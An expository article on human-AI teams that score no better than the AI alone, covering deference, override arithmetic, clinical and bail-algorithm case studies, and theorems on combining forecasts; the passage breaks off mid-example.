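# Rubber-stamp equilibria: when a human-AI team scores no better than the AI alone

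## Team scores and the baselines needed to read them

A human-AI team consists of a person and an AI system working on the same task, usually with the person making the final decision. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan alongside a detection program and a programmer accepting or rejecting code that an AI suggests. Researchers and employers generally judge the team by the quality of its finished work. But when the AI is the stronger partner, the person can often get a good result by approving whatever it produces, and the team's work is then only as good as the AI's own.

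Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, observed something close to this in an experiment on logical reasoning. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 multiple-choice problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), along with a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A button copied the whole problem, answer options included, for pasting into the chat. Participants had to send the AI at least one message per problem and could send more. Most rarely prompted it more than once per question, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the research from Aalto University, the lead institution. When Fernandes and colleagues sorted the participants' descriptions of what they had done, 145 of the 246 (59%) fell into a group that pasted in the question and trusted the answer without examining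 it.

*Deference* means adopting the AI's answer as the final answer, and *full delegation* is a policy of deferring on every case. An *override* is a final answer that differs from the AI's. It is good if it corrects an AI error and bad if it replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one. Deferring is sensible when the AI is more accurate than the person and the person cannot tell whether its answer is right. *Automation bias* is narrower than deference and means the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

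### One set of numbers

Working out what the human and the AI each contributed takes three scores. The *team score* is the performance of the human and the AI together. The *human-alone score* is the performance of the same people on the same tasks without the AI, and the *AI-alone score* is the performance of the same AI on those tasks without any human involvement. Two differences between these scores are easy to confuse. *Uplift* is the team score minus the human-alone score, which measures what the AI adds to the person. The *gain over AI alone* is the team score minus the AI-alone score, which measures what the person adds to the AI and can be negative. A team achieves *complementarity* when it scores higher than both the human alone and the AI alone.

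Comparing team scores with baselines requires a measure of success that is independent of the human teammate, such as an answer key, a confirmed diagnosis or a test suite for code. If the teammate's approval counted as success, a person who approved everything would earn a perfect score whatever the AI produced.

For the LSAT experiment the figures come out as follows.

| Measure | Correct answers out of 20 |
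|---|---|
| Human-alone score | 9.45 |
| AI-alone score (mean of 100 runs) | 13.65 |
| Team score | 12.98 |
| Uplift | +3.53 |
| Gain over AI alone | −0.67 |

People with the AI solved over a third more problems than people without it. However, a participant who pasted in every question and copied out every answer could have expected to score roughly 13.65, about two thirds of a question more than the average team. This difference is small but statistically significant (p < .001), and comparing only people with and without the AI would miss it. Even the 145 people who said they took the AI's answers on trust averaged 13.01, presumably because they sometimes overrode the AI or prompted it less effectively than the researchers had.

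Fernandes and colleagues also report that 55% of participants beat ChatGPT's average, and they read this as the human-AI pair overtaking the AI in slightly more than half of cases. That reading is too generous. Scores are whole numbers, so everyone with 14 or more counts as beating the average, and the AI's own score varies from run to run, so some of its solo runs would beat its average too. Comparing the means is a better guide, and the AI's mean is higher. Participants seem to have suspected that the AI would do better alone. Afterwards they guessed, on average, that they had solved 16.5 problems with the AI, that they would have solved 11.6 without it, and that the AI would have solved 17.7 on its own. These guesses were too high, but they correctly ranked the AI alone first, the team second and the unaided person last.

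The human-alone score comes from an earlier sample of 3,543 people who answered the same problems unaided, not from the people who worked with the AI. The published version of the research fixed this with a second study, according to *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025). That study divided 452 people into a group with the AI and a group without it, and the group with the AI again scored higher.

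The AI-alone figure has gone out of date faster. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documents a language model that answered every question correctly on an officially disclosed LSAT. When the AI alone gets a perfect score, a team can only match that score or fall below it, however skilled or careful the person is.

### How often the AI-alone score is missing

Most experiments on human-AI teams do not permit the comparison above because nobody tested the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, but only 171 of those effects come with an AI-alone score. Human-alone scores are more common partly because a paper had to report them to be included, while AI-alone scores were optional. Still, researchers could have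 collected AI-alone scores at little expense, since running a model on test questions costs far less than recruiting people to answer them.

Whether teams appear to do better or worse depends on the baseline. Across all 1,955 effects, teams outscored humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but across the 171 with both baselines, they scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever partner did better alone. The smaller set may differ from the rest in other ways, and results varied widely across experiments, so neither average predicts what a particular hospital or software firm would find. But the group's 2024 review found the same pattern in an almost entirely separate set of studies on mostly older, non-generative systems.

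That earlier review also found that teams tended to beat both partners when the human was the better performer and to fall short of the better partner when the AI was, as Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. Berger and colleagues recoded all 74 studies and suspect that the design of the experiments is partly to blame. The typical study ran for a single session of about 30 trials and never told participants which answers had been right. Only 10 studies had conditions with such feedback. These showed somewhat better team results, but the evidence is tentative and no study had varied feedback experimentally. The averages therefore mostly describe people who had little chance to learn when their AI partner goes wrong.

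### Three outcomes when the AI is stronger

When the AI alone scores higher than people alone, as it did on the LSAT problems, the team can score above, level with or below the AI.

A team achieves complementarity when it scores higher than the AI alone. An average of 14.5 on the LSAT problems would have qualified, and to reach it people would have had to correct more of the AI's errors than they added of their own.

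A human-AI team can score the same as the AI alone in two ways. The person may accept all of the AI's answers, or may override some and introduce as many errors as they correct. For example, someone who changes two of the AI's 20 answers, correcting one and making the other wrong, ends up with the AI's score. Matching scores therefore do not prove that the person deferred to the AI, which requires a record of which answers the person changed.

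A team that scores below the AI may still show substantial uplift, as the LSAT teams did. In such a team, the person has made the AI's output worse, usually through bad overrides. Teams that score below the AI and teams that merely equal it both lack complementarity, but they need different remedies. A team that loses points to bad overrides would score higher if the person interfered less. When the person already defers on everything, the team can improve only if the person finds the AI's errors.

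The *rubber-stamp equilibrium* is a stable state in which the human approves nearly everything, the team score equals the AI-alone score, and nobody involved gains by changing their own behaviour. The last condition makes it an equilibrium in the economist's sense. A tired reviewer may also rubber-stamp work, but may stop once rested. In the equilibrium, a reviewer who started checking carefully would spend more time and might well lower the score, so the habit persists without enforcement. The LSAT experiment does not establish that such a state had formed, since it lasted 42 minutes on average and its teams scored slightly below the AI. It does show how readily people rubber-stamp when the AI is better than they are and copying takes one click.

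### Why researchers want to score teams at all

Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI systems, test the AI by itself. In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that the field should make more use of *centaur evaluations*, in which a human and an AI solve tasks together and are scored as a pair.

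They give three reasons for scoring human-AI teams. Benchmarks influence research, so scoring teams would shift developers towards systems that augment people rather than replace them. Qualities such as interpretability and helpfulness concern a human user, so an evaluation that includes one can measure them directly. Joint tasks can also be harder and more realistic than existing tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, adds that exam-style benchmarks saturate because they no longer distinguish the leading models once all of them score near the top.

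*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) had earlier made the economic argument behind the first reason. When AI lets people do things they could not do before, they remain indispensable to the work and can bargain for a share of its value, but when it imitates what they already do, employers can replace them, and they lose economic and then political power. By this argument, it matters a great deal whether the person in a team contributes anything, because an employee who rubber-stamps the AI's output formally works with it but is as replaceable as one whose job it has taken over.

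The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists three components that the designer of a centaur evaluation must specify: the human (who takes part and with what training), the interface (what the person and the model can each see and do), and the scoring (how outcomes count, including any limits on time and computation). Transcripts of the interaction are optional. Each choice affects how much the human defers to the model. The LSAT experiment's copy button, for instance, was part of the interface, and a tight time limit in the scoring would discourage checking.

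Kulveit, Leech and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different emphasis in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (ICML, 2026). They share the worry about replacement, and they also argue that solo benchmarks neglect abilities a good collaborator needs, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty, adapting to the partner's intentions and helping the partner learn. They add that some risks and benefits arise only when humans and AI work together. They note that tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon already test a human-AI team, and that examining the model alone would understate the danger.

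Neither paper proposes abolishing solo testing. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers: cheap solo benchmarks for screening, simulated human partners for quick iteration, and real participants for systems close to deployment. Testing with real participants is slow and expensive, and differences in their skill and motivation make the results noisy. Simulated partners can't fully replace them, because current ones probably underrepresent the biases and fatigue of real users. A simulated partner that never tires may keep checking the AI's answers long after a person would have started approving them without checking.

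Both proposals include several measures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls for human-only and AI-only baselines alongside the centaur score, measures of uplift in both directions (how much the person improves with the AI and the AI with the person), and the marginal value of human time. Kulveit and colleagues would measure task performance, outcomes for the human, such as learning and appropriate reliance on the AI, and the fluency of the collaboration, such as how well the partners recover from mistakes. Their sketch of a first coding test includes an AI-alone condition. A team that rubber-stamps could do very well on task performance but badly on nearly every other measure.

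Relying on a team score alone is risky because people can raise it by collaborating well or by handing the task to a stronger AI, and the two can produce the same score. This makes team scores vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop measuring what it was chosen for once it becomes a target.

In their plain-language summary, Haupt and Brynjolfsson describe many people solving a writing or coding task with different AI models, after which evaluators compare the outcomes. If every participant defers completely, each team scores what its model would have scored alone. A leaderboard of the teams would then rank the models in the same order as a benchmark without human participants.

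One defence is to choose tasks on which deferring to the AI fails. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark, requires tasks that leading AI agents cannot complete without human guidance. Formally, the probability that the agent solves the task alone must not exceed a low threshold. Purely manual work must also be a poor strategy, so that each partner needs the other. This defence works only while the tasks stay hard for agents, and coding agents have improved quickly. Once an agent exceeds the threshold on a task, the task no longer belongs in the benchmark, and a person can score well by approving the agent's code.

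## Why full delegation raises the score when the AI is stronger

Approving a stronger AI's answers tends to raise the team score, mostly for arithmetic reasons. The simplest case is a yes/no decision, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Suppose a person forms a judgement, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. If the person never changes a judgement that the AI agrees with, the final answer can differ from the AI's only in cases where the two initially disagreed.

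On cases without an override, the team and the AI give the same answer, so they are right or wrong together. A good override adds one correct answer to the AI's total, and a bad override takes one away. With both expressed as a share of all cases,

*team score = AI-alone score + good overrides − bad overrides.*

When a person and the AI give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them must be right, so every override either fixes a mistake or introduces one. Overriding therefore raises the score only if more than half of the overrides are right. With three or more options, a person can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect the score, so the overrides that fix mistakes must outnumber those that introduce them.

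The identity also limits how far a person can move the team's score. Someone who overrides 2% of the AI's answers can change the score by at most two percentage points. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right on 66.7% of cases and people follow it on 66.7%. If people override only the AI's errors, the team scores 100%, and if they override only its correct answers, the team scores 33.3%. This range narrows as people follow the AI more often, and at full delegation the team's score equals the AI's.

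### Who is right when the two disagree

Cases where the person and the AI are both right or both wrong affect their scores equally, so the AI's lead in accuracy must come entirely from the cases on which they disagree. If the AI is more accurate overall, it is right in more than half of those disagreements, whether or not the two tend to err on the same cases. Deferring every time therefore makes sense for someone who cannot tell which disagreements the AI gets right.

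For example, take a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 95% of the time, and let their errors be independent. Out of 100 cases, the expected numbers are:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 4 |
| Person wrong | 19 | 1 |

The person and the AI disagree on 23 cases, and the person is right in four of these, or about 17%. Always deferring to the AI scores 95%, always overriding it in a disagreement scores 80%, and tossing a coin at each disagreement scores 87.5% on average. Someone who always knew which of the two was right would score 99%, missing only the case that both get wrong.

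The referee's score shows that the weaker partner can contribute, but it is hard for the team to benefit. The person has four chances to correct the AI and 19 chances to spoil a correct answer, so the team beats the AI only if the person is more than 4.75 times as likely to stand by their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong. Suppose they stand firm on three quarters of the disagreements where they are right and one quarter of those where they are wrong. They can tell to some degree when the AI is wrong, but on average they make three good overrides and 4.75 bad ones, and the team scores 93.25%, lower than the AI alone.

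A better AI makes this harder. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99% and the person's stays at 80%, the person is right in only about 4% of disagreements. They must then be nearly 25 times as likely to stand firm when right as when wrong. The perfect referee would add only 0.8 percentage points to the AI's score, compared with four points before.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a similar pattern in an online experiment where people classified statements as true or false with the help of GPT-4o's predictions. When the AI was confident, people who saw its prediction would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. The best policy was to let the AI decide the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, which was more accurate than full delegation. An August 2026 revision estimated that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy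 would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full delegation. The estimate combines the newer model's predictions with the earlier data on people, so it assumes that people would respond to the new model's predictions as they did to the old one's.

Theoretical work also supports this. In the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), complementarity arises only at intermediate levels of AI capability, if at all, and above those levels bypassing the human is optimal. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two well-calibrated forecasts into a yes/no answer will in some settings do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it practically always defers to the same partner.

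### Counting overrides

To apply the identity to real decisions, researchers need a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses such records to sort decisions into eight "reliance patterns", according to whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right or wrong.

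One of their datasets comes from an experiment in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). Twelve radiologists in Italy looked for abnormalities in knee MRI scans. They recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%. The table gives the eight patterns and the number of knee decisions in each.

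| First judgement | AI | Final answer | What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | a shared error stood | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | the doctor dropped a shared error | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | the doctor wrongly kept their own answer | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | the doctor accepted a correction | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | the doctor wrongly followed the AI | 21 |
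| right | wrong | right | the doctor rightly kept their own answer | 202 |
| right | right | wrong | the doctor dropped a shared correct answer | 11 |
| right | right | right | a shared correct answer stood | 947 |

Campagner and colleagues define a condition called *Human Correction*, which holds when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final answer matches the person's rather than the AI's. In the table, the AI was wrong in 202 of these cases and right in 238, so the radiologists did not meet the condition. They prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final answer is always the shared one when the two agree, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for complementarity.

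The proof uses an identity. When the team keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree, its gain over the AI alone equals its good overrides minus its bad ones. Human Correction makes that difference positive, so the team beats the AI. Since the AI already beats the person, the team beats both. Conversely, a team that beats the AI must have more good overrides than bad ones. The theorem is close to a restatement of the identity and does not explain how people come to override well. It is useful in practice because a hospital could test for complementarity by counting the two kinds of override, provided that it learns the true diagnosis and records the doctor's first opinion.

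People occasionally abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed, as the radiologists did 12 times. Campagner and colleagues cover these cases with a more general theorem. The team then beats the AI only if all good overrides, including the rare reversals of a shared error, outnumber all bad ones. It beats the person alone only if changes that correct the person's first answer outnumber changes that turn a right answer wrong.

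The table contains 1,548 decisions on the knee scans. The radiologists' first judgements were right 76.3% of the time, the AI 80.2%, and the final answers 77.3%. With the reversals included, there were 203 good overrides and 249 bad ones, so the team got 46 fewer answers right than the AI. Full delegation would therefore have scored three percentage points higher than the radiologists' final answers. A perfect referee would have reached 94.6%, more than 14 points above full delegation.

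That large potential went unused because the radiologists could barely tell when to keep their own answer. They disagreed with the AI 507 times and were right in 44% of those cases. In the 440 cases where they kept their own answer, they were right 46% of the time, barely better than if they had picked the 440 at random. The 94.6% may also be higher than a real system would allow. The researchers decided where the simulated AI went wrong, and a real AI might fail more often on the scans that doctors also find difficult.

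### Seven clinical case studies

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven clinical datasets. In each, the clinician answered, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. One dataset is the knee study. In another, 21 cardiology readers interpreted 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), and in a third, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays. Three more come from a group of 274 medical professionals across Europe who judged endoscopy videos for bleeding potential, inflammatory lesions of the small bowel and the activity of ulcerative colitis. In the last, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions in 504 video clips. The spinal and colorectal studies used real AI systems, and the others used simulated ones.

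The table below gives the scores calculated from their counts. The last two columns show how many points people lost by wrongly keeping their own answer and by wrongly following the AI.

| Case study | Human-alone score | AI-alone score | Team score | Wrongly kept own answer | Wrongly followed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 238 | 21 |
| ECG | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 102 | 12 |
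| Bleeding potential | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 649 | 75 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 350 | 61 |
| Spinal X-ray | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 9 | 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 345 | 141 |
| Colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 251 | 540 |

The teams achieved complementarity in three of the seven studies: spinal X-ray, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. In all three, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, though by only one percentage point in the X-ray study. In the four studies where the AI was stronger, the teams scored above the unaided clinicians but below the AI. Full delegation would have raised these teams' scores by between 0.5 points (small-bowel lesions) and 5.6 points (bleeding potential).

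The X-ray result is the most striking but the least secure, because it rests on only 12 images and 288 decisions. Some of those decisions are presumably repeat readings, since seven doctors reading 12 images once would make only 84. The orthopaedists changed an answer that matched the AI's 26 times, and 16 of those changes were wrong. Their other changes were good enough to outweigh these errors.

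### Did a strong AI stop people from correcting it?

In all four failures, Campagner and colleagues counted far more points lost to people wrongly keeping their own answer than to people wrongly following the AI. The ratio was lowest for the small-bowel lesions, at nearly six to one, and was about eleven to one for the knee scans. These counts do not fit the "dominance trap" they see in the failures. They suggest that a strong AI can prevent complementarity because people come to rely on it too much and stop catching its mistakes.

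The AI was right in most disagreements in these studies, so people had more chances to lose points by keeping their answer than by switching. But they also wrongly kept their answer at a higher rate than they wrongly switched. In the four failures, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 85% to 91% of cases, while those who were wrong when the AI was right switched in only 16% to 41%.

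The successful teams are not evidence for the trap either. In the colorectal study, when clinicians were right and the AI disagreed, they switched to the AI's wrong answer more than a third of the time. This is the only one of the seven studies in which wrongly following the AI did more damage than wrongly keeping one's own answer. The team still scored higher than the clinicians or the AI alone, because the clinicians also accepted over three quarters of the AI's corrections.

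The teams failed to outscore the AI mainly because people wrongly kept their own answers. If they had done this half as often, and changed nothing else, all four teams would have outscored the AI. If they had instead never wrongly followed the AI, only the small-bowel team would have outscored it.

A simpler explanation is that people hold on to their first answer at similar rates whatever the AI's quality. A stronger AI is right in a larger share of disagreements, so the same stubbornness leads to more bad overrides. Human Correction can then fail even if people stay just as vigilant. Cabitza and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the knee radiologists relied on the AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues found the same tendency among their fact-checkers and attributed it almost entirely to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, rather than to distrust of the AI.

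The order of steps in the seven studies, in which people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, probably contributed. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025), the source of the three datasets on the 274 professionals, discusses this order, which is deliberate friction meant to prevent mindless reliance. It may therefore hide the overreliance that the dominance trap describes, which could still occur where people see the AI's answer first. One remedy that Campagner and colleagues propose is to require users to record their judgement before seeing the AI's advice. That remedy looks doubtful, because the clinicians in all four failures had already done so.

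In the 2023 experiments, some groups saw the AI's answer together with the case, and their results are a reason not to assume that full delegation is the best possible policy. The AI was right 70% of the time, more often than unaided novices (45%) or experts (66%), but ECG readers who saw its answer with the case scored 82% to 83%. They beat the AI by a wide margin, although they were different people from the readers who answered first, and the first five cases all came with correct advice, which may have encouraged trust. Radiologists who answered first also outscored the AI, at 84% to 85%, on scans where it gave only its diagnosis. When it added a heat map to explain the diagnosis, their scores fell to between 73% and 80%. The later count pools scans with and without heat maps, and its overall figure of 77.3% is lower than these averages would suggest.

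### Judges who override a bail algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied real decisions by judges in a large mid-Atlantic city about whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicts the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends release or detention, but judges often override it.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the economists compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved had it released the same share of defendants. This required estimating how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. For that estimate, they relied on the court's roughly random assignment of defendants to judges, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar people.

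On average, overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. Full delegation would therefore reduce misconduct overall, but it would also lose the improvements made by the remaining 10% of judges, who did better than the algorithm.

A court could not easily pick those judges out in advance. They resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. A court would need each judge's record of good and bad overrides to know whose discretion to keep. Without those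 records, a single rule for all judges would either lose the skilled overrides or allow the bad ones.

### Adding the cost of human time

So far the comparison has treated human attention as free. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, put a price on it. In their model a correct decision earns one point and a wrong one loses β points. The person can accept the AI's answer at no cost or solve the task personally at a cost of λ points in time and effort. If the person would be right with probability *a* and the AI's answer is right with probability *c*, then

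- accepting is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)β, and
- solving is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ.

Accepting is therefore the better choice whenever *c* is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). If the score deducts nothing for time, the person should accept only answers at least as reliable as their own, but any deduction lowers that threshold. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a person who never makes a mistake, a penalty of one point for an error and a deduction of half a point for time. Even this person should accept any answer with at least a 75% chance of being right.

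The same payoffs change the break-even point for overrides. Suppose that each override takes λ points' worth of work and that a fraction *q* of overrides are right. An override then gains (2*q* − 1)(1 + β) points on average, so it is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds ½ + λ/(2(1 + β)). With the values above, more than 62.5% of overrides must be right. Someone who is right in 55% of their overrides raises the team score, but the improvement is worth less than the work it takes.

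Even this calculation favours the human reviewer, because it counts time only for the answers they change, and a reviewer must also check the answers they approve. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI answers and overrides ten, six of them rightly. The team gains two correct answers. With a one-point penalty for errors, each is worth two points, so the 100 checks add four points. Checking is worthwhile only if the time it takes is valued at less than 0.04 points per answer, or 2% of the difference between a right and a wrong decision. If the penalty were 99 points instead of one, the same checks would be worthwhile at up to two points each. Counting the reviewer's time therefore strengthens the case for full delegation most in routine work, where a single error does little harm, and much less in work such as cancer screening.

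*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) extends the analysis by letting the worker choose how hard to check. The worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to the AI. If they delegate, they choose how much effort to put into looking for errors, from none to full effort. They find more errors with more effort, but with diminishing returns. When they find one, they redo the task and succeed with their usual probability. The model assumes that checking never leads the worker to discard a correct answer, so it leaves out bad overrides.

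Full delegation without checking can still be the best choice. The benefit of the first bit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, because checking a correct answer finds no errors. In the researchers' illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If that rose to 95%, the error rate would fall from 35% to 5% and the benefit would fall to a seventh, while the effort stayed the same. A worker would then have to be seven times as good at turning initial effort into detected errors for checking to remain worthwhile.

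The best choice also changes abruptly. In the basic model, the value of delegating rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks that the worker hands over, so the worker should delegate either everything or nothing. The best choice therefore falls into one of three regions, which are manual work, delegation with checking and delegation without checking. A small improvement in the AI can move a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every task unchecked. The switch is more gradual if delegating becomes more burdensome the more a worker does it, but Huang and colleagues find that the three regions remain, with a zone of partial delegation between them. They also assume that an error usually matters more to the employer than to the worker, so a worker can be right, given their own stakes, to stop checking when the employer would rather they continued.

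## When a weaker human partner can still raise the score

A person who is less accurate than the AI can correct it only on cases where they are right and it is wrong. These cases often arise because the person has information the AI lacks. A doctor may have talked to the patient while the AI has seen only the scan, and the minority of bail judges who outperformed the algorithm made better use of facts outside its data. A person may also interpret the same information differently from the AI, and so make mistakes on different cases. Either advantage helps only if the person can recognise when to use it.

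### How good a warning sign must be

In the earlier example of an 80% accurate person and a 95% accurate AI, only the person is right in four cases out of 100, and only the AI is right in 19. Suppose the person overrides the AI only when they notice a warning sign, such as a symptom that does not fit its diagnosis. These overrides raise the team's score only if the sign is more than 4.75 times (19 divided by 4) as likely to appear when only the person is right as when only the AI is right.

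Suppose a sign appears in half of the four cases that need an override and in 5% of the 19 where an override would be a mistake, so it is ten times as likely in the first group. Acting on it produces two good overrides and 0.95 bad ones on average, which raises the team score to 96.05%.

When errors are independent, the required ratio equals the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. Here those odds are 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the required ratio is 19/4, or 4.75. The table shows how the ratio changes if the AI improves and the person's accuracy stays at 80%.

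| AI accuracy | Only the person is right, per 10,000 cases | Only the AI is right, per 10,000 cases | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 1,800 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 400 | 1,900 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 80 | 1,980 | 24.75 |
| 99.9% | 8 | 1,998 | 249.75 |

When the AI improves, a habit that used to raise the team's score can start to lower it. With the 99% accurate AI, a person who acts on the same warning sign makes 40 good overrides and 99 bad ones in 10,000 cases, so the team scores 98.41%, below the AI alone. The person is as skilled as before, but should now ignore a sign they were previously right to act on.

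They may also struggle to notice that the sign has stopped working. Someone who handles 100 cases a week would encounter about four correctable errors a week with the 95% accurate AI. With the 99.9% accurate AI, they would encounter one about every 12 weeks, which would give them little chance to learn what its errors look like.

These figures assume that the AI's remaining errors look no different from its earlier ones. If a 99% accurate AI made all its errors on handwritten documents, a person who read handwriting well could take over those documents and raise the score. A weaker partner can therefore still help a very accurate AI, but as the AI improves, they need to know more precisely where it fails.

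### Why confidence alone is not a safe guide

Peng and colleagues proved a no-free-lunch theorem showing that, when two partners disagree, following the more confident one can fail even if both judge their own uncertainty perfectly.

The theorem concerns yes/no questions on which two or more partners each give a probability that the answer is yes. Their forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 70% of the cases to which a partner gives a 70% chance turn out to be yes. A partner working alone answers yes when the forecast is above 50% and no when it is below. A collaboration rule uses only the partners' forecasts and always returns the same answer for the same forecasts. Examples include averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident partner.

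Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate partner. They call it *non-collaborative* if it always gives one particular partner's answer, except possibly when some partner gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. If the chosen partner's forecast is exactly 50%, the rule must always break the tie the same way. They prove that every reliable rule is non-collaborative.

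For any rule that does not always follow the same partner, the proof constructs a setting in which the rule is less accurate than every partner. Such a rule goes against each partner on some combination of forecasts. For each partner, the proof creates a set of cases where that combination appears only when the rule's answer is wrong. The partners stay calibrated because they cannot distinguish these cases from others in which the opposite answer is correct. On this set, the rule is less accurate than the partner it overruled and no more accurate than any other partner. Pooling the sets for all the partners produces the required setting.

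The construction gives the following 64 cases for the rule "follow the more confident partner".

| Cases | Correct answer | Person's forecast of yes | AI's forecast of yes | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 60% | 10% | no |
| 2 | no | 60% | 0% | no |
| 27 | no | 0% | 10% | no |
| 3 | yes | 10% | 60% | no |
| 2 | no | 0% | 60% | no |
| 27 | no | 10% | 0% | no |

Both partners are calibrated. For example, the AI forecasts 10% on 30 cases, and the answer is yes in three of them. Each partner alone gets 59 of the 64 cases right, but the rule gets 58. Its six errors are the cases where one partner forecasts 60% and the other forecasts 10%. The rule follows the 10% forecast because it is further from 50%, but the answer in these cases is always yes. A partner's forecasts can therefore be accurate on average but badly wrong in the cases where the other partner gives a particular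 forecast.

Someone with records of past cases, showing both partners' forecasts and the correct answers, would learn that 60% paired with 10% means yes, and could then answer all 64 correctly. Peng and colleagues observe that many successful machine learning methods use such records to learn when to trust each source. In "learning to defer", for instance, developers train a system on records of human and AI performance to decide which cases to pass to a person.

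A team can also avoid a rubber-stamp equilibrium if its partners are known to err independently, because it then doesn't have to learn how their judgements relate. Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic result about voting, shows that if several jurors err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. But we can't assume that a person and an AI err independently, especially if they look at the same evidence.

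The exception for certainty suggests that a weaker partner can help if the team defers to the AI except when the person is certain it has made a mistake. When a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 100%, the answer is always yes, whatever the other partner believes. A 95% forecast doesn't carry the same guarantee, because it may be wrong in exactly the cases where the AI disagrees. The guarantee also requires the person's certainty to be justified, which is a demanding condition for someone who tends to be overconfident.

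Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that people used a looser version of this strategy in an earlier experiment, where participants who chatted with a language model outscored both the model and unaided people. They reanalysed the data and found that, on factual exam questions, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That would raise the score without any skill at judging the model's arguments, but the benefit shrinks as models learn what their users know.

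The theorem is a worst-case result and does not imply that most human-AI teams will fail. It covers rules that use only the partners' forecasts. A person can also look at the case itself and may recognise a type of question that the AI often gets wrong. The theorem also concerns the share of yes/no questions answered correctly. If the team instead reports a probability and is scored by squared error, averaging the forecasts always scores at least as well as the worse partner. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

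### When each partner is better at something

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model a person and an algorithm whose average errors each vary from one kind of case to another. On each kind, the team's error lies between the person's and the algorithm's, depending on how much weight the person's judgement receives.

Complementarity, where the team beats both partners, is impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. The team can do no better than the stronger partner on any kind, so it cannot do better overall. Complementarity is also impossible if the person's judgement always gets the same weight, because the team must rely more on the person where the person is better.

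Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors and an algorithm that grade the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 to 5. On average the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.50. There are two equally common kinds of patient. In the first example below, the doctors' judgement gets 90% of the weight on the first kind and 10% on the second. In the other examples, it gets 25% on the first kind and 75% on the second.

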